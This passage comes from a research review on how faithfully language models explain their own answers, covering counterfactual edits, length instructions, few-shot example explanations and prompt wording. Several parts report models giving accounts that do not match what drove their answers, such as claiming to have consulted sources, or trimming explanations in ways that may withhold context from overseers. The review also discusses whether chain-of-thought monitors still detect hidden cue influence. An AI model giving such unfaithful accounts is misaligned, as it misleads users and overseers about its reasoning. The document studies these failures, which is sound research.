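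In one of the maths problems, a man fills a box with sweets, starting with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new session, it answered 26.

This example shows why the maths scores are so low. The model has to write a problem with a specified answer and then solve it without writing out any working, so it can fail through bad arithmetic alone. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it understands its own decisions.

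Leaving the conversation visible raised the median maths score from 4% to 54%. The model could then simply repeat the requested number. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take this as a sign of flawed reasoning, since the earlier messages should be irrelevant to the solution. On DiscrimEval and the film reviews, however, leaving the conversation visible lowered the median score.

Models produced fewer valid edits with the rationale prompt than with the plain one on DiscrimEval, FolkTexts and the film reviews. On DiscrimEval, most models also made smaller edits with the rationale prompt, which resembles the trade-off in the tabular study. On MGNLI, however, several models rewrote far more of the sentence with the rationale prompt, despite being told to keep changes to a minimum.

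### More favourable results

Randl and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked each model for a version of the text that would flip its assessment "while changing as few words in the original review as possible". For film reviews, the edits were valid 95% of the time for Gemma 7B and 94% for Llama 3 8B, but only 39% for Gemma 2B. Llama 3, for example, changed "Alas, these are only hints" to "And indeed, these are more than just hints". The researchers conclude that such edits are a promising alternative to methods like LIME if users tailor the prompt to the task and check every edit.

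Their results were much worse for food recalls, where 11% to 41% of edits were valid. The models usually identified the right words but didn't replace them with anything that would change the answer. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. Randl and colleagues hadn't specified in the prompt which of the six hazard types the edited recall should belong to, and they suggest that naming one would help.

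Larger models can also produce valid edits when the prompt asks for small ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and e-SNLI, using a prompt that named the target answer and asked for a minimal edit. For film reviews, 3% of the smallest Llama model's edits were valid, compared with 82% for the largest Llama and 94% for the largest Qwen. Across all tests, the share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their plain-prompt results the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets.

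Kalyvas and colleagues also compared this prompt with two others. One kept the original question and answer in the conversation while the model wrote its edit, and the other asked the model to list the decisive words first. On average, 62% of edits were valid with the basic prompt, 65% with the conversation and 63% with the word list. The word-list prompt beat the basic prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers describe it as less faithful. It did worse for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Its edits more often changed words that people had marked as evidence, which makes them more plausible but not more faithful.

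The study of database records by Teofili and colleagues gives less support to self-generated counterfactuals. In their example, a model classifies a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 as different cameras, and changing "D850" to "D750" would make the records match. They compared the model's own counterfactuals and scores with those from search algorithms, and the algorithms did better overall. One algorithm, CERTA, finds a record that gets the opposite answer and copies its values into the original, field by field, until the model's answer changes. Another, MINUN, looks for the shortest series of word changes that does the same. Both algorithms test changes on the model instead of predicting their effect.

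### Task, prompt or definition of success

The studies differ in both what they asked for and what they found. The ranges below cover the models in each study, and all the text results come from the basic or plain prompt except where marked in the table.

| Study and task | Target answer named | Small edit requested | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, house prices | Yes | No | 78–100% |
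| Mayne and colleagues, house prices | Yes | Yes | 10–40% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, film reviews | Yes | No | 42–99% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, film reviews, rationale prompt | Yes | Yes | 24–95% |
| Randl and colleagues, film reviews | Implied (two possible answers) | Yes | 39–95% |
| Randl and colleagues, food recalls | No | Yes | 11–41% |
| Kalyvas and colleagues, film reviews | Yes | Yes | 3–94% |

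The prompt explains part of the disagreement. The food recall results probably suffered because the prompt didn't name a target. For house prices, the models and inputs stayed the same, and asking for a small edit caused the sharp fall. But asking for a small edit isn't enough on its own to cause failure, because capable models managed it for film reviews.

The task matters because changing one word in a review, such as "dull" to "engaging", can reverse its opinion, while removing 500 square feet from a house barely affects its price. A model can therefore follow the instruction to change few words and still produce a review far beyond the model's decision boundary, whereas a change to a house that is small in Gower's distance usually leaves the input close to where it started.

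More detailed inputs may also make it harder for some models to produce valid edits. With plain prompts and the same $50,000 income threshold, Llama 3.3 70B produced valid edits for 100% of the questions in the tabular study, which described a person by age and education alone, but for only 67% of the fuller descriptions in FolkTexts. By contrast, Gemma 2 27B scored at least 99% on both.

The studies also define success differently. In the maths example, the model's answer changed from 16 to 26. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues counted this as a failure because the target was 25, but it would count as valid if the answer only had to change. The two definitions are the same for tasks with only two possible answers.

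The definition of minimality makes a bigger difference. Randl and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, without knowing the smallest edit that would have worked. In an example from the second study, an edit turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Changing only one of these criticisms might have been enough, but neither study checked. The favourable results therefore show that larger models can reverse a review's sentiment with limited rewriting, but not that the models can identify which change was necessary, which they failed to do in the tabular study.

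A user can address some of this by testing the edit in a new session, then undoing its changes one at a time to see which ones the new answer depends on. For the house in the worked example, this means restoring the two bathrooms, the floor and the area in turn. Each test takes one more query, but the result no longer depends on how well the model predicts its own answers.

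## Asking for short or detailed explanations

Prompters can specify the length of an explanation written in ordinary sentences. A short explanation may leave out something that influenced the answer. A long one is less likely to, but it will probably mention details that made no difference. Whether short or long explanations score as more faithful depends largely on how heavily the measure penalises each mistake.

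### Five length instructions

In a 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues controlled the length of explanations by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "Your explanation should be very concise." Other versions asked for a "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanation, and a fifth left the sentence out. The instruction came after the ten solved examples and just before the new problem. It set no word limit and did not define "concise".

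For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the concise prompts scored higher than the comprehensive ones on both the CCT and the phi-CCT, which correlate an inserted word's effect on the answer with whether the explanation mentions it. These scores don't necessarily mean that the model is more faithful when it is brief, because part of the advantage comes from the insertions, which rarely changed the model's answer. On ComVE, one of the common-sense datasets, only about 280 of the 20,000 insertions (1.4%) did, so ideal explanations would leave out the inserted word in nearly all cases.

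### Mention rates

Siegel and colleagues treat each explanation as a guess about which inserted words were influential, meaning that they changed the answer. They can then use two standard measures of how well a classifier guesses:

True positive rate (TPR) = influential words mentioned ÷ all influential words

False positive rate (FPR) = uninfluential words mentioned ÷ all uninfluential words

In the earlier table of 1,000 insertions, the explanations mentioned 30 of the 50 influential words and 190 of the 950 others, so the TPR is 0.60 and the FPR is 0.20. The TPR is the same as the Counterfactual Test score, which does not measure the FPR.

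The phi-CCT depends on both rates and on k, the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones:

phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) ÷ √((TPR × k + FPR) × ((1 − TPR) × k + (1 − FPR)))

This is the earlier phi-CCT formula with the four counts written in terms of rates. If P words are influential and N are not, the explanations mention TPR × P of the influential words and FPR × N of the others. The numerator, ad − bc, then simplifies to P × N × (TPR − FPR).

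When influential words are rare, k is close to zero, so the terms containing it almost vanish from the denominator. This leaves roughly √(FPR × (1 − FPR)), which depends only on how often the explanations mention words that made no difference. As the FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.50, this quantity grows from 0.22 to 0.50. If longer explanations raise the FPR by that much, the gap between TPR and FPR must more than double to keep the score the same.

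### The same explanations in a different order of merit

Suppose a model mentions 30% of influential words and 5% of the others when a prompt asks it to be concise, and 90% and 50% when a prompt asks for detail. These rates are invented, but the scores follow from the formula:

| | Concise prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| phi-CCT if 1.4% of the words are influential | 0.13 | 0.09 |
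| phi-CCT if 50% of the words are influential | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The concise prompt scores higher when 1.4% of the inserted words are influential, as on ComVE, but the detailed prompt scores higher when half are. The two would tie at about 22%. The rate at which the model mentions each kind of word is the same in the last two rows, so the ranking reverses only because the mix of inserted words differs.

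The scores are also low because few words are influential. Explanations that mentioned every influential word and only 5% of the others would be very good by most standards, but their phi-CCT on ComVE would be 0.46. Siegel and colleagues found that the CCT is sensitive to this imbalance too, although no equally simple formula describes the effect, because the CCT also accounts for how much each word changed the probabilities.

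A faithfulness score can also be misleadingly high when answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the Counterfactual Test to models that answer questions about images. One version of its score is 1 minus the share of all examples in which a change to the input altered the answer and the explanation didn't mention that change. If only 1.4% of answers changed, a model that never mentioned the input changes would still score 0.986. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the input changes that did alter the answer.

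### Combining several lengths in one score

F-AUROC, the other measure that Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids the imbalance by using only the two rates. It takes its name from the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common way to judge a classifier that can be more or less cautious. The calculation has three steps:

1. Plot each length instruction as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis.
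2. Add the points (0, 0), for explanations that mention no inserted words, and (1, 1), for explanations that mention them all. The corner (1, 0) completes the shape.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and measure its area.

For a single prompt, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR) ÷ 2. In the invented example, this gives 0.625 for the concise prompt and 0.70 for the detailed one. With both prompts on the same plot, the area is the sum of three strips under the upper edge:

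0.05 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.75

We can join the points with straight lines because a user could achieve any rates along them by choosing between the prompts at random. Tossing a coin each time would give a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.275, halfway between the two prompts' rates.

A score of 0.5 means mentions are unrelated to influence, and a score of 1 requires a prompt that makes the model mention every influential word and no others. A model scores well if its short explanations keep the influential words and its longer ones add the rest. It also has to follow the length instruction. If the model in the example had given its detailed explanation in response to both prompts, the two points would have coincided and the score would have been 0.70 instead of 0.75. Siegel and colleagues didn't fit a smooth curve through the points, partly because the curve might credit a model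 with levels of detail it couldn't produce.

F-AUROC measures a model together with a set of prompts, so users can't rely on it to choose among those prompts. Siegel and colleagues recommend it when a model can give explanations at several levels of detail, because it depends less on how much the model writes by default.

The measure has limits. The points on the plot may describe different decisions, as in any comparison between prompts. The TPR is also much less certain than the FPR, since on ComVE it is based on a few hundred insertions. Chance variation tends to raise the score slightly because the shape always extends to the outermost points.

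F-AUROC also shares the weaknesses of tests that insert a single word and search for it in the explanation, and some of these affect short and long explanations differently. A long explanation may contain the inserted word only because it quotes the question, while a short one may paraphrase the word. A detailed explanation might also use its extra length to describe how several facts combine, which these tests don't score.

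### Larger models and instruction tuning

Within each family of models, the larger ones had a higher F-AUROC. Siegel and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes that answered before explaining. At a given rate of needless mentions, the larger models mentioned more of the words that had changed their answers, so their higher scores can't be due simply to writing longer or shorter explanations.

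Similarly, in the edited texts that Kalyvas and colleagues studied, the main difference was that larger models more often edited the parts that mattered for the decision, not that their edits were longer or broader.

Of the faithfulness measures that rose with accuracy in the 2025 study, F-AUROC was the most strongly related to it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that F-AUROC may be less noisy than the others because the imbalance doesn't affect it. Another possible reason is that F-AUROC and accuracy both partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. A model gets a higher F-AUROC if it varies the length of its explanations on request, and a reply in the wrong format counts as an error in the accuracy figures. Some of the smallest models had so much trouble with the format that their accuracy was below chance.

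The authors hypothesize that faithfulness will keep improving as models grow, without any special techniques, but they are cautious because they tested only everyday questions. They propose studying tasks on which a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information it was told to ignore, which would give it an incentive to hide how it decided. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, which is another reason for caution.

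Instruction tuning had less effect than model size. It let the prompter control the length of explanations, and different length instructions produced different combinations of TPR and FPR, but it didn't clearly improve the tradeoff between the two. Pretrained and instruction-tuned models of the same size often lay on roughly the same curve, with one further along it because its explanations were longer. A length instruction seems to work the same way, trading omissions for needless mentions without making the model better at identifying which words influenced it.

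### Cutting an explanation to a fixed length

Later studies have looked at length in other ways, though few measure how well an explanation reports the model's own decision. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, used exact word limits instead of words like "concise". Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 2,590 school science questions and explained their answers. The researchers then asked for nine shorter versions of each explanation, cut by 10% to 90%. For example, the 20% cut for a 50-word explanation set a limit of 40 words.

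To test how much the shortened explanations still conveyed, the researchers masked any part that stated the answer outright, then gave each explanation and its question to a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Moderately shortened explanations often supported the correct answer about as well as the full ones, but very heavy cuts made the results worse. The experiment covered English and Persian.

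This is useful evidence that explanations contain padding, but not about their faithfulness. An explanation would score well if it gave a sound scientific argument for a correct answer that the model had chosen because of a planted hint, while an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong answer would score badly. The small model also got 71% of the English questions right without any explanation, which left many of the explanations with little to add.

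*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also measured usefulness, and likewise found no clear relationship between the length of explanations and how much they helped a model that received them as examples.

### Training a model to mention only what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, gave models no length instruction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to mention an inserted random word or hint (such as "My teacher believes the answer is A") if it had changed the answer, and to leave it out otherwise. The reward was 1 when the explanation did this and 0 when it didn't.

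The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions were influential. Otherwise, a model could have earned a high reward by never mentioning insertions, since most are not influential in unbalanced data. On balanced data, always or never mentioning the insertion earns an average reward of only 0.5.

After training, the phi-CCT for random words reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. These scores are higher than they would be in the 2025 study because the data were balanced between influential and non-influential words. For example, a model with a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23 would score 0.54 on balanced data but only 0.15 if 1.4% of the words were influential. Cheah and colleagues also warn that they judged influence by the answers the models gave before training, so part of the gain may have come from changes in the answers.

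The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this strategy "risk-averse", because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention an uninfluential word by accident. They found no significant increase in copying from the question, so the models weren't passing the test by repeating everything. But they think the shorter explanations may omit context that a human overseer needs. Unlike an instruction to be concise, the training shortened some explanations more than others, depending on whether the model had something to disclose.

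### Shorter reasoning before the answer

Length can matter differently when the text comes before the answer, because shortening it may change how the model decides. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought. One method is close to a length instruction, since it adds a target such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and trains the model to meet it. The others cut off long responses during training or reward a correct response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

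The researchers measured faithfulness with NSG, the share of an observer's prediction errors that the model's text removes. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. When the prompt included target lengths, Olmo 3's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its NSG fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But when Qwen3-8B was trained with the reward for shorter responses, its reasoning became 65% shorter, at about 350 tokens, and its NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

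Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to lower consistency, meaning that the models more often gave different answers to the same question. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

The clearest case is a task in which the Olmo model judged whether patients had diabetes. Before training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with a target length of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in about half of its attempts for patients with prediabetic glucose and in a quarter for those with normal levels. In its reasoning for prediabetic patients, it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably depended on glucose,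 so NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

The researchers also tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell when a cue had changed the answer. The cues included a user's political leanings and a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. The monitor could mostly still do this after the training, although very heavy shortening could make it less reliable. Any decline tracked how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not its absolute length. One sentence can be enough to disclose a cue's influence, whereas explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, so a length that suits one purpose may be far too short for another.

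### Choosing a length

A user who reads an explanation knows which factors it mentions but not which ones mattered. The invented rates show how length affects what they can infer. Out of 10,000 inserted words, of which 1.4% are influential, the two prompts would give:

| | Concise prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 42 of 140 | 126 of 140 |
| Uninfluential words mentioned | 493 of 9,860 | 4,930 of 9,860 |
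| Share of mentioned words that were influential | 8% | 2.5% |
| Share of omitted words that were influential | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Someone who wants the main reason for a decision has reason to ask for a short explanation, because a factor's mention there is stronger evidence that it influenced the decision than a mention in a detailed one. An auditor who wants a list of possible influences to test should ask for a detailed explanation, because a factor's omission from it is stronger evidence that the factor did not matter. The auditor should accept that many of the listed influences will turn out not to matter.

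The auditor shouldn't rely on the omissions, though, because Siegel and colleagues measured mentions of random adjectives and adverbs, which a model has no particular reason to leave out. Asking for more detail may do little to reveal the influence of, say, an applicant's postcode if the model tends to give more acceptable reasons instead.

A user can also ask for both lengths. Siegel and colleagues gave each length instruction in a separate prompt, where it could affect the answer as well as the explanation. In a chat, the user can avoid this by getting the answer first, then asking for a short and a detailed explanation of that answer. The user can then change the input to test the factors in the short explanation first, followed by any others in the detailed one.

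## Putting example explanations in the prompt

A few-shot prompt can also show the model what an explanation should look like by including one in each solved example. The model tends to copy the length and style of those explanations and the kind of reason they give. In the prompts that Siegel and colleagues published with their 2025 study, the explanation in one e-SNLI example is only "A yellow shirt cannot be red." The explanation in an ECQA example, about a silly but exciting film, covers why watching it brought enjoyment and then why the other options are wrong. A model that imitates the ECQA examples will mention much more of the question, whether or not its answer depended on the parts it mentions.

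Models also copy flaws in the example explanations. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 with examples from CoS-E, a dataset with many badly written explanations. GPT-3 repeated a stock phrase from the dataset about rivers that "flow trough" valleys, including the misspelling.

A more serious risk is that the model copies an account of how someone else found the answer. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes two human explanations of medical exam answers that both begin, "We refer to Wikipedia articles on medicine for help." A model that imitates them may write the same sentence without consulting anything.

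### Early experiments with GPT-3

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 shaped this line of research. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are outdated, but the difficulties in interpreting them remain.

Until then, researchers had usually trained models on large collections of human explanations. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could explain their answers with only a few dozen examples. They used e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC, a dataset of posts to classify as offensive or not. They trained several smaller models on 48 examples at a time, but put 28 to 45 examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of training it. Annotators judged whether each explanation of a correct answer justified that answer, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6,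 those of the largest trained models 43.4, and those written by people 76.3.

These scores measure plausibility, and a more accurate model didn't necessarily score higher. On ComVE, the largest trained model got 89% of answers right and GPT-3 got 74%, but GPT-3's explanations scored 42.2, compared with 33.4 for the trained model's.

The SBIC results show how imitation can inflate such a score. Every inoffensive post in the examples had the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive." The models learned to repeat it, and GPT-3 scored 92.7 on inoffensive posts but only 52.6 on offensive ones. The sentence justifies the answer, but it would fit any post that the model called inoffensive, so it doesn't explain why the model classified a particular post that way.

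Wiegreffe and colleagues asked annotators to choose between GPT-3's explanations and those crowdworkers had written for existing datasets. At first, the example explanations in the prompt also came from crowdworkers. The researchers then wrote better ones for the same examples and repeated the comparison. The table shows which explanation the annotators preferred; the remaining cases were ties.

| Dataset | Crowdworkers' examples: GPT-3 preferred | Crowdworkers' examples: human preferred | Researchers' examples: GPT-3 preferred | Researchers' examples: human preferred |
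|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

Better examples produced explanations that people liked more, but GPT-3 was explaining correct answers supplied in the prompt, not its own. The researchers chose this setup because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to avoid bias against explanations when they disagreed with the model's answer. They also found that GPT-3 could explain an answer equally well whether or not it would have chosen it. For this reason, the researchers called its explanations unreliable and advised against using them in real applications.

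The same paper describes a way to get more acceptable explanations. GPT-3 wrote five for each question, and a second model, trained on annotators' judgements, picked the best. For 79.5% of the common-sense questions, at least one of the five satisfied all three annotators, compared with 46.3% when GPT-3 wrote only one. The second model was given the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but no information about how GPT-3 would have chosen an answer, so it could select only for plausibility.

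### Explanations that contradict the question or the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, did have models explain their own answers. They tested four models on 250 questions from each of three datasets: one with questions about short artificial stories, one with questions about several encyclopedia paragraphs (some of them misleading), and e-SNLI. Each prompt contained 6 to 32 solved examples, which had no explanations, an explanation before each answer (EP), or an explanation after each answer (PE). The table gives the accuracy of the two stronger models.

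| Model | Dataset | No explanations | EP | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Artificial stories | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| InstructGPT | Encyclopedia paragraphs | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| InstructGPT | e-SNLI | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Artificial stories | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Encyclopedia paragraphs | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | e-SNLI | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

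On the artificial stories, text-davinci-002 gained nine points under PE, where it answered before writing any explanation. The gain must come from the explanations in the examples, which were already in the prompt when the model answered. Adding example explanations may therefore change the decision that the model is asked to explain.

Ye and Durrett then checked whether each explanation was factual (it agreed with the text in the question) and consistent (the answer followed from the explanation). InstructGPT made both kinds of error. When asked how many chapters an artist's best-known manga had, it wrote 64, although the text gave 24 for that series and 64 for a different one. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, it correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but answered Atzerodt.

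The order of the answer and explanation affected which failure was more common. When InstructGPT answered questions about the artificial stories first, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with the answer but only 51.6% were factual. The factual explanations nearly always accompanied correct answers, so after a wrong answer the model usually misreported the story in a way that supported that answer. When it explained first, 72.8% of the explanations were factual, but more than a third of the answers didn't follow from them.

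Neither check measures faithfulness. If the model answered 64 because it confused the two series, its explanation was false about the manga but accurate about the cause of the answer. The Atzerodt case is better evidence of a gap between explanation and answer, though the model may have used the dates and compared them wrongly.

Non-factual explanations often accompanied wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett trained a small program to estimate from the explanation whether InstructGPT's answer was reliable. Using these estimates improved performance on all three datasets.

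### The same examples with and without explanations

Siegel and colleagues (2025) measured how human explanations in the prompt affect faithfulness. They gave instruction-tuned models solved examples with human explanations in one setting and with answers alone in the other. They always included the explanations for pretrained models.

The direction of the effect depended on the dataset. Instruction-tuned models appeared to give the most faithful explanations on ECQA, while the pretrained models, which imitated people most closely, scored highest on e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues call the differences significant but show their size only in charts.

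The most likely cause is length. Human explanations are shorter than those of instruction-tuned models on e-SNLI and ComVE, and longer on ECQA. The pretrained models' explanations were almost exactly as long as the human ones, and adding human examples moved the instruction-tuned models' explanations towards that length. Where the human explanations were short, models that imitated them mentioned fewer inserted words, both those that had changed the answer and those that hadn't. On ECQA they mentioned more of both. Brief examples, like an instruction to be concise, can therefore raise the phi-CCT without helping the model identify what influenced its answer.

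The two settings also differed in wording, at least in the sample prompts that Siegel and colleagues published. Without example explanations, the prompt asked the model to explain "why you chose that label". With them, the prompt described an explanation as a statement of why the selected answer "is chosen" and told the model to continue in the same format. Only the first version asked about the model's own choice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

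Some of the human explanations are also poor examples to copy. In one e-SNLI item, two old men doze in the sun, and the correct answer is that two men are sleeping outside. The explanation is "the men are old", which is irrelevant to whether they are sleeping outside.

Surprisingly, pretrained models that continued a pattern of human explanations did about as well overall as instruction-tuned models that were asked to explain themselves. This may be because, as noted earlier, people and competent models often solve easy problems in the same way. To test this, Siegel and colleagues suggest using ambiguous tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, and changing the input in ways that affect only some of those routes. Researchers could then check whether the explanation describes the route the model took. If every example in the prompt explained its answer by the same route, the test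 would also show whether models give that route in their explanations when they took another.

### Examples that the model writes itself

If human explanations don't suit a model, the prompter can have it write its own. Zhao and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Give the model a question with its answer and the instruction "Explain how to reach this answer."
2. Discard the explanation if it doesn't lead the model back to that answer.
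3. Put five questions with their explanations and answers into a prompt, followed by a new question.

In a second version, the model explained each answer in five different ways, and the researchers picked one at random. They tested both versions with GPT-3.5 on two sets of medical exam questions and on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take some reasoning.

| Examples in the prompt | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
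|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| Human explanations | 53.1% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| The model's own explanations | 53.2% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| The model's own, one of five picked at random | 56.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

The model's own explanations gave higher accuracy than human-written ones, but the plain version gained only 0.1 to 2.4 points. The second version gained about four points, but it also made the explanations more varied, so not all of that gain comes from who wrote them.

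For MedMCQA, Zhao and colleagues compared the wording and medical terms of the model's explanations with those of the human ones and found an average similarity of only about 15%. The model's explanations were also more uniform in length, while the human ones ranged from a single line to a full paragraph.

Zhao and colleagues think examples work best when they resemble the text a model learned from, and that a model's own explanations are the easiest way to get such text. They tested this by giving five models examples from different sources:

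| Model answering | Its own explanations | Human explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.6% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.5% | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 43.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 57.1% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 55.6% | 57.5% |

All five models did better with their own explanations than with human ones, and Llama 2 7B did better with its own examples than with those written by GPT-3.5, a stronger model. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B to explain answers the way Phi-3 mini did. With Mistral's new explanations as examples, Phi-3 mini's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.3%. This supports the idea that familiar phrasing helps, but the researchers didn't examine the training data, so they didn't show that the phrasing is familiar from there.

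### Why the accuracy gain says little about faithfulness

A false example explanation can still help a model answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain randomly chosen wrong answers, then used those explanations as examples. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points on any dataset. They conclude that an explanation's phrasing probably matters more than its correctness.

To test what they describe as faithfulness, the researchers added each explanation to its question and checked whether the model then gave the answer it had explained. It did so for 94.2% of explanations from Mistral 7B, 98.3% from GPT-3.5 and 93.9% from Llama 2 13B. But the researchers had supplied those answers, so the explanations weren't accounts of decisions the model had made. An explanation can also pass the test because it reveals the answer.

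One of the published explanations shows how easy it is to pass. Asked to explain why Cape Town is south of the Equator, the model wrote that you can see this "by looking at a map". This leads to the right answer and is a fair response to a request for how to reach it, but the model hadn't looked at a map. The human explanation, that Cape Town is in South Africa and all of South Africa lies south of the Equator, is at least reasoning that a language model could have used.

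Zhao and colleagues also tested only the explanations that served as examples. For the new questions, they measured accuracy but not whether the explanations reported what had determined the answers. Researchers could test this by inserting words or planting cues in those questions, once with human-written explanations in the prompt and once with the model's own. They would need to match the two sets of explanations for length, since Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that length alone could produce a difference.

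## Wording, roles and automatic prompt search

Prompts with the same order, form, length and examples can still word the request differently. One might address the model as a doctor, while another tells it to admit any outside influence. If such differences mattered much, users could get more faithful explanations just by rewording the request, and results from one wording would be a poor guide to another.

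### The same question in three roles

Mayne and colleagues tested whether wording affected NSG, the share of an observer's prediction errors that explanations remove. They gave Qwen3-32B three versions of their prompts about heart disease, income and breast cancer recurrence. The versions differed mainly in the role they assigned. For heart disease, the model was a "medical diagnosis assistant", then a physician, then a cardiologist. For income, the original version named no profession, and the other two made the model an economic analyst and a labour economist.

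| Role | Observers' accuracy without explanations | Observers' accuracy with explanations | NSG | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 80.5% | 27.4% | 23.7–30.8% |
| Professional | 71.4% | 79.9% | 29.9% | 26.4–33.4% |
| Specialist | 71.3% | 78.9% | 26.3% | 22.8–29.7% |

The intervals overlap, and Mayne and colleagues report no significant effect, but the experiment could only have detected a fairly large one. Each interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so if the estimates were independent, two of them would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant. In the earlier test of swapped explanations, the models' own explanations beat those of other models by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so a change in wording could cancel that whole advantage without producing a significant difference here.

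The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. Observers were most accurate with the original prompt's explanations, but the professional role has the highest NSG because its observers started from a lower baseline. That baseline may be lower because the new role changed some of the model's answers.

Testing one model with three similar prompts can't show that wording is unimportant. Every role suited the task, and no prompt asked the model to describe its own decision rather than the patient's condition. The request also varied slightly across the heart disease prompts, from "a detailed explanation" to "your reasoning". Mayne and colleagues treat the question as open and suggest using automatic methods such as GEPA to search for prompts that produce more faithful explanations. In GEPA, a language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on its results.

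### Asking what "you" would answer

Madsen and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked for the judgement of "you", "a human" or nobody in particular. This hardly changed the share of faithful explanations from Llama 2 70B. It hardly changed the model's accuracy either, so the task seems to have been much the same under all three wordings.

The similar results give no sign that the "you" wording drew on self-knowledge, but they don't rule it out. The test covered only correctly classified inputs, on which the model's judgement and a person's would usually agree. Any difference between the wordings would be easier to detect on questions where a planted cue had led the model to an answer few people would give.

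One rewording did make a difference on some tasks. Madsen and colleagues asked the model to edit an input so that its answer would change, and either named the new answer or asked for the opposite of the current one. The two wordings gave similar results for film reviews, which have only two possible sentiments. The results differed on the multiple-choice tasks because several answers could count as "the opposite", so the rewording changed what the model had to do.

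Madsen and colleagues also point out that we learn less from a failed check than from a successful one, because a different prompt might still have produced a faithful explanation. Trying more wordings can uncover such a prompt, but it can't prove that none exists.

### When a comma changes the answer

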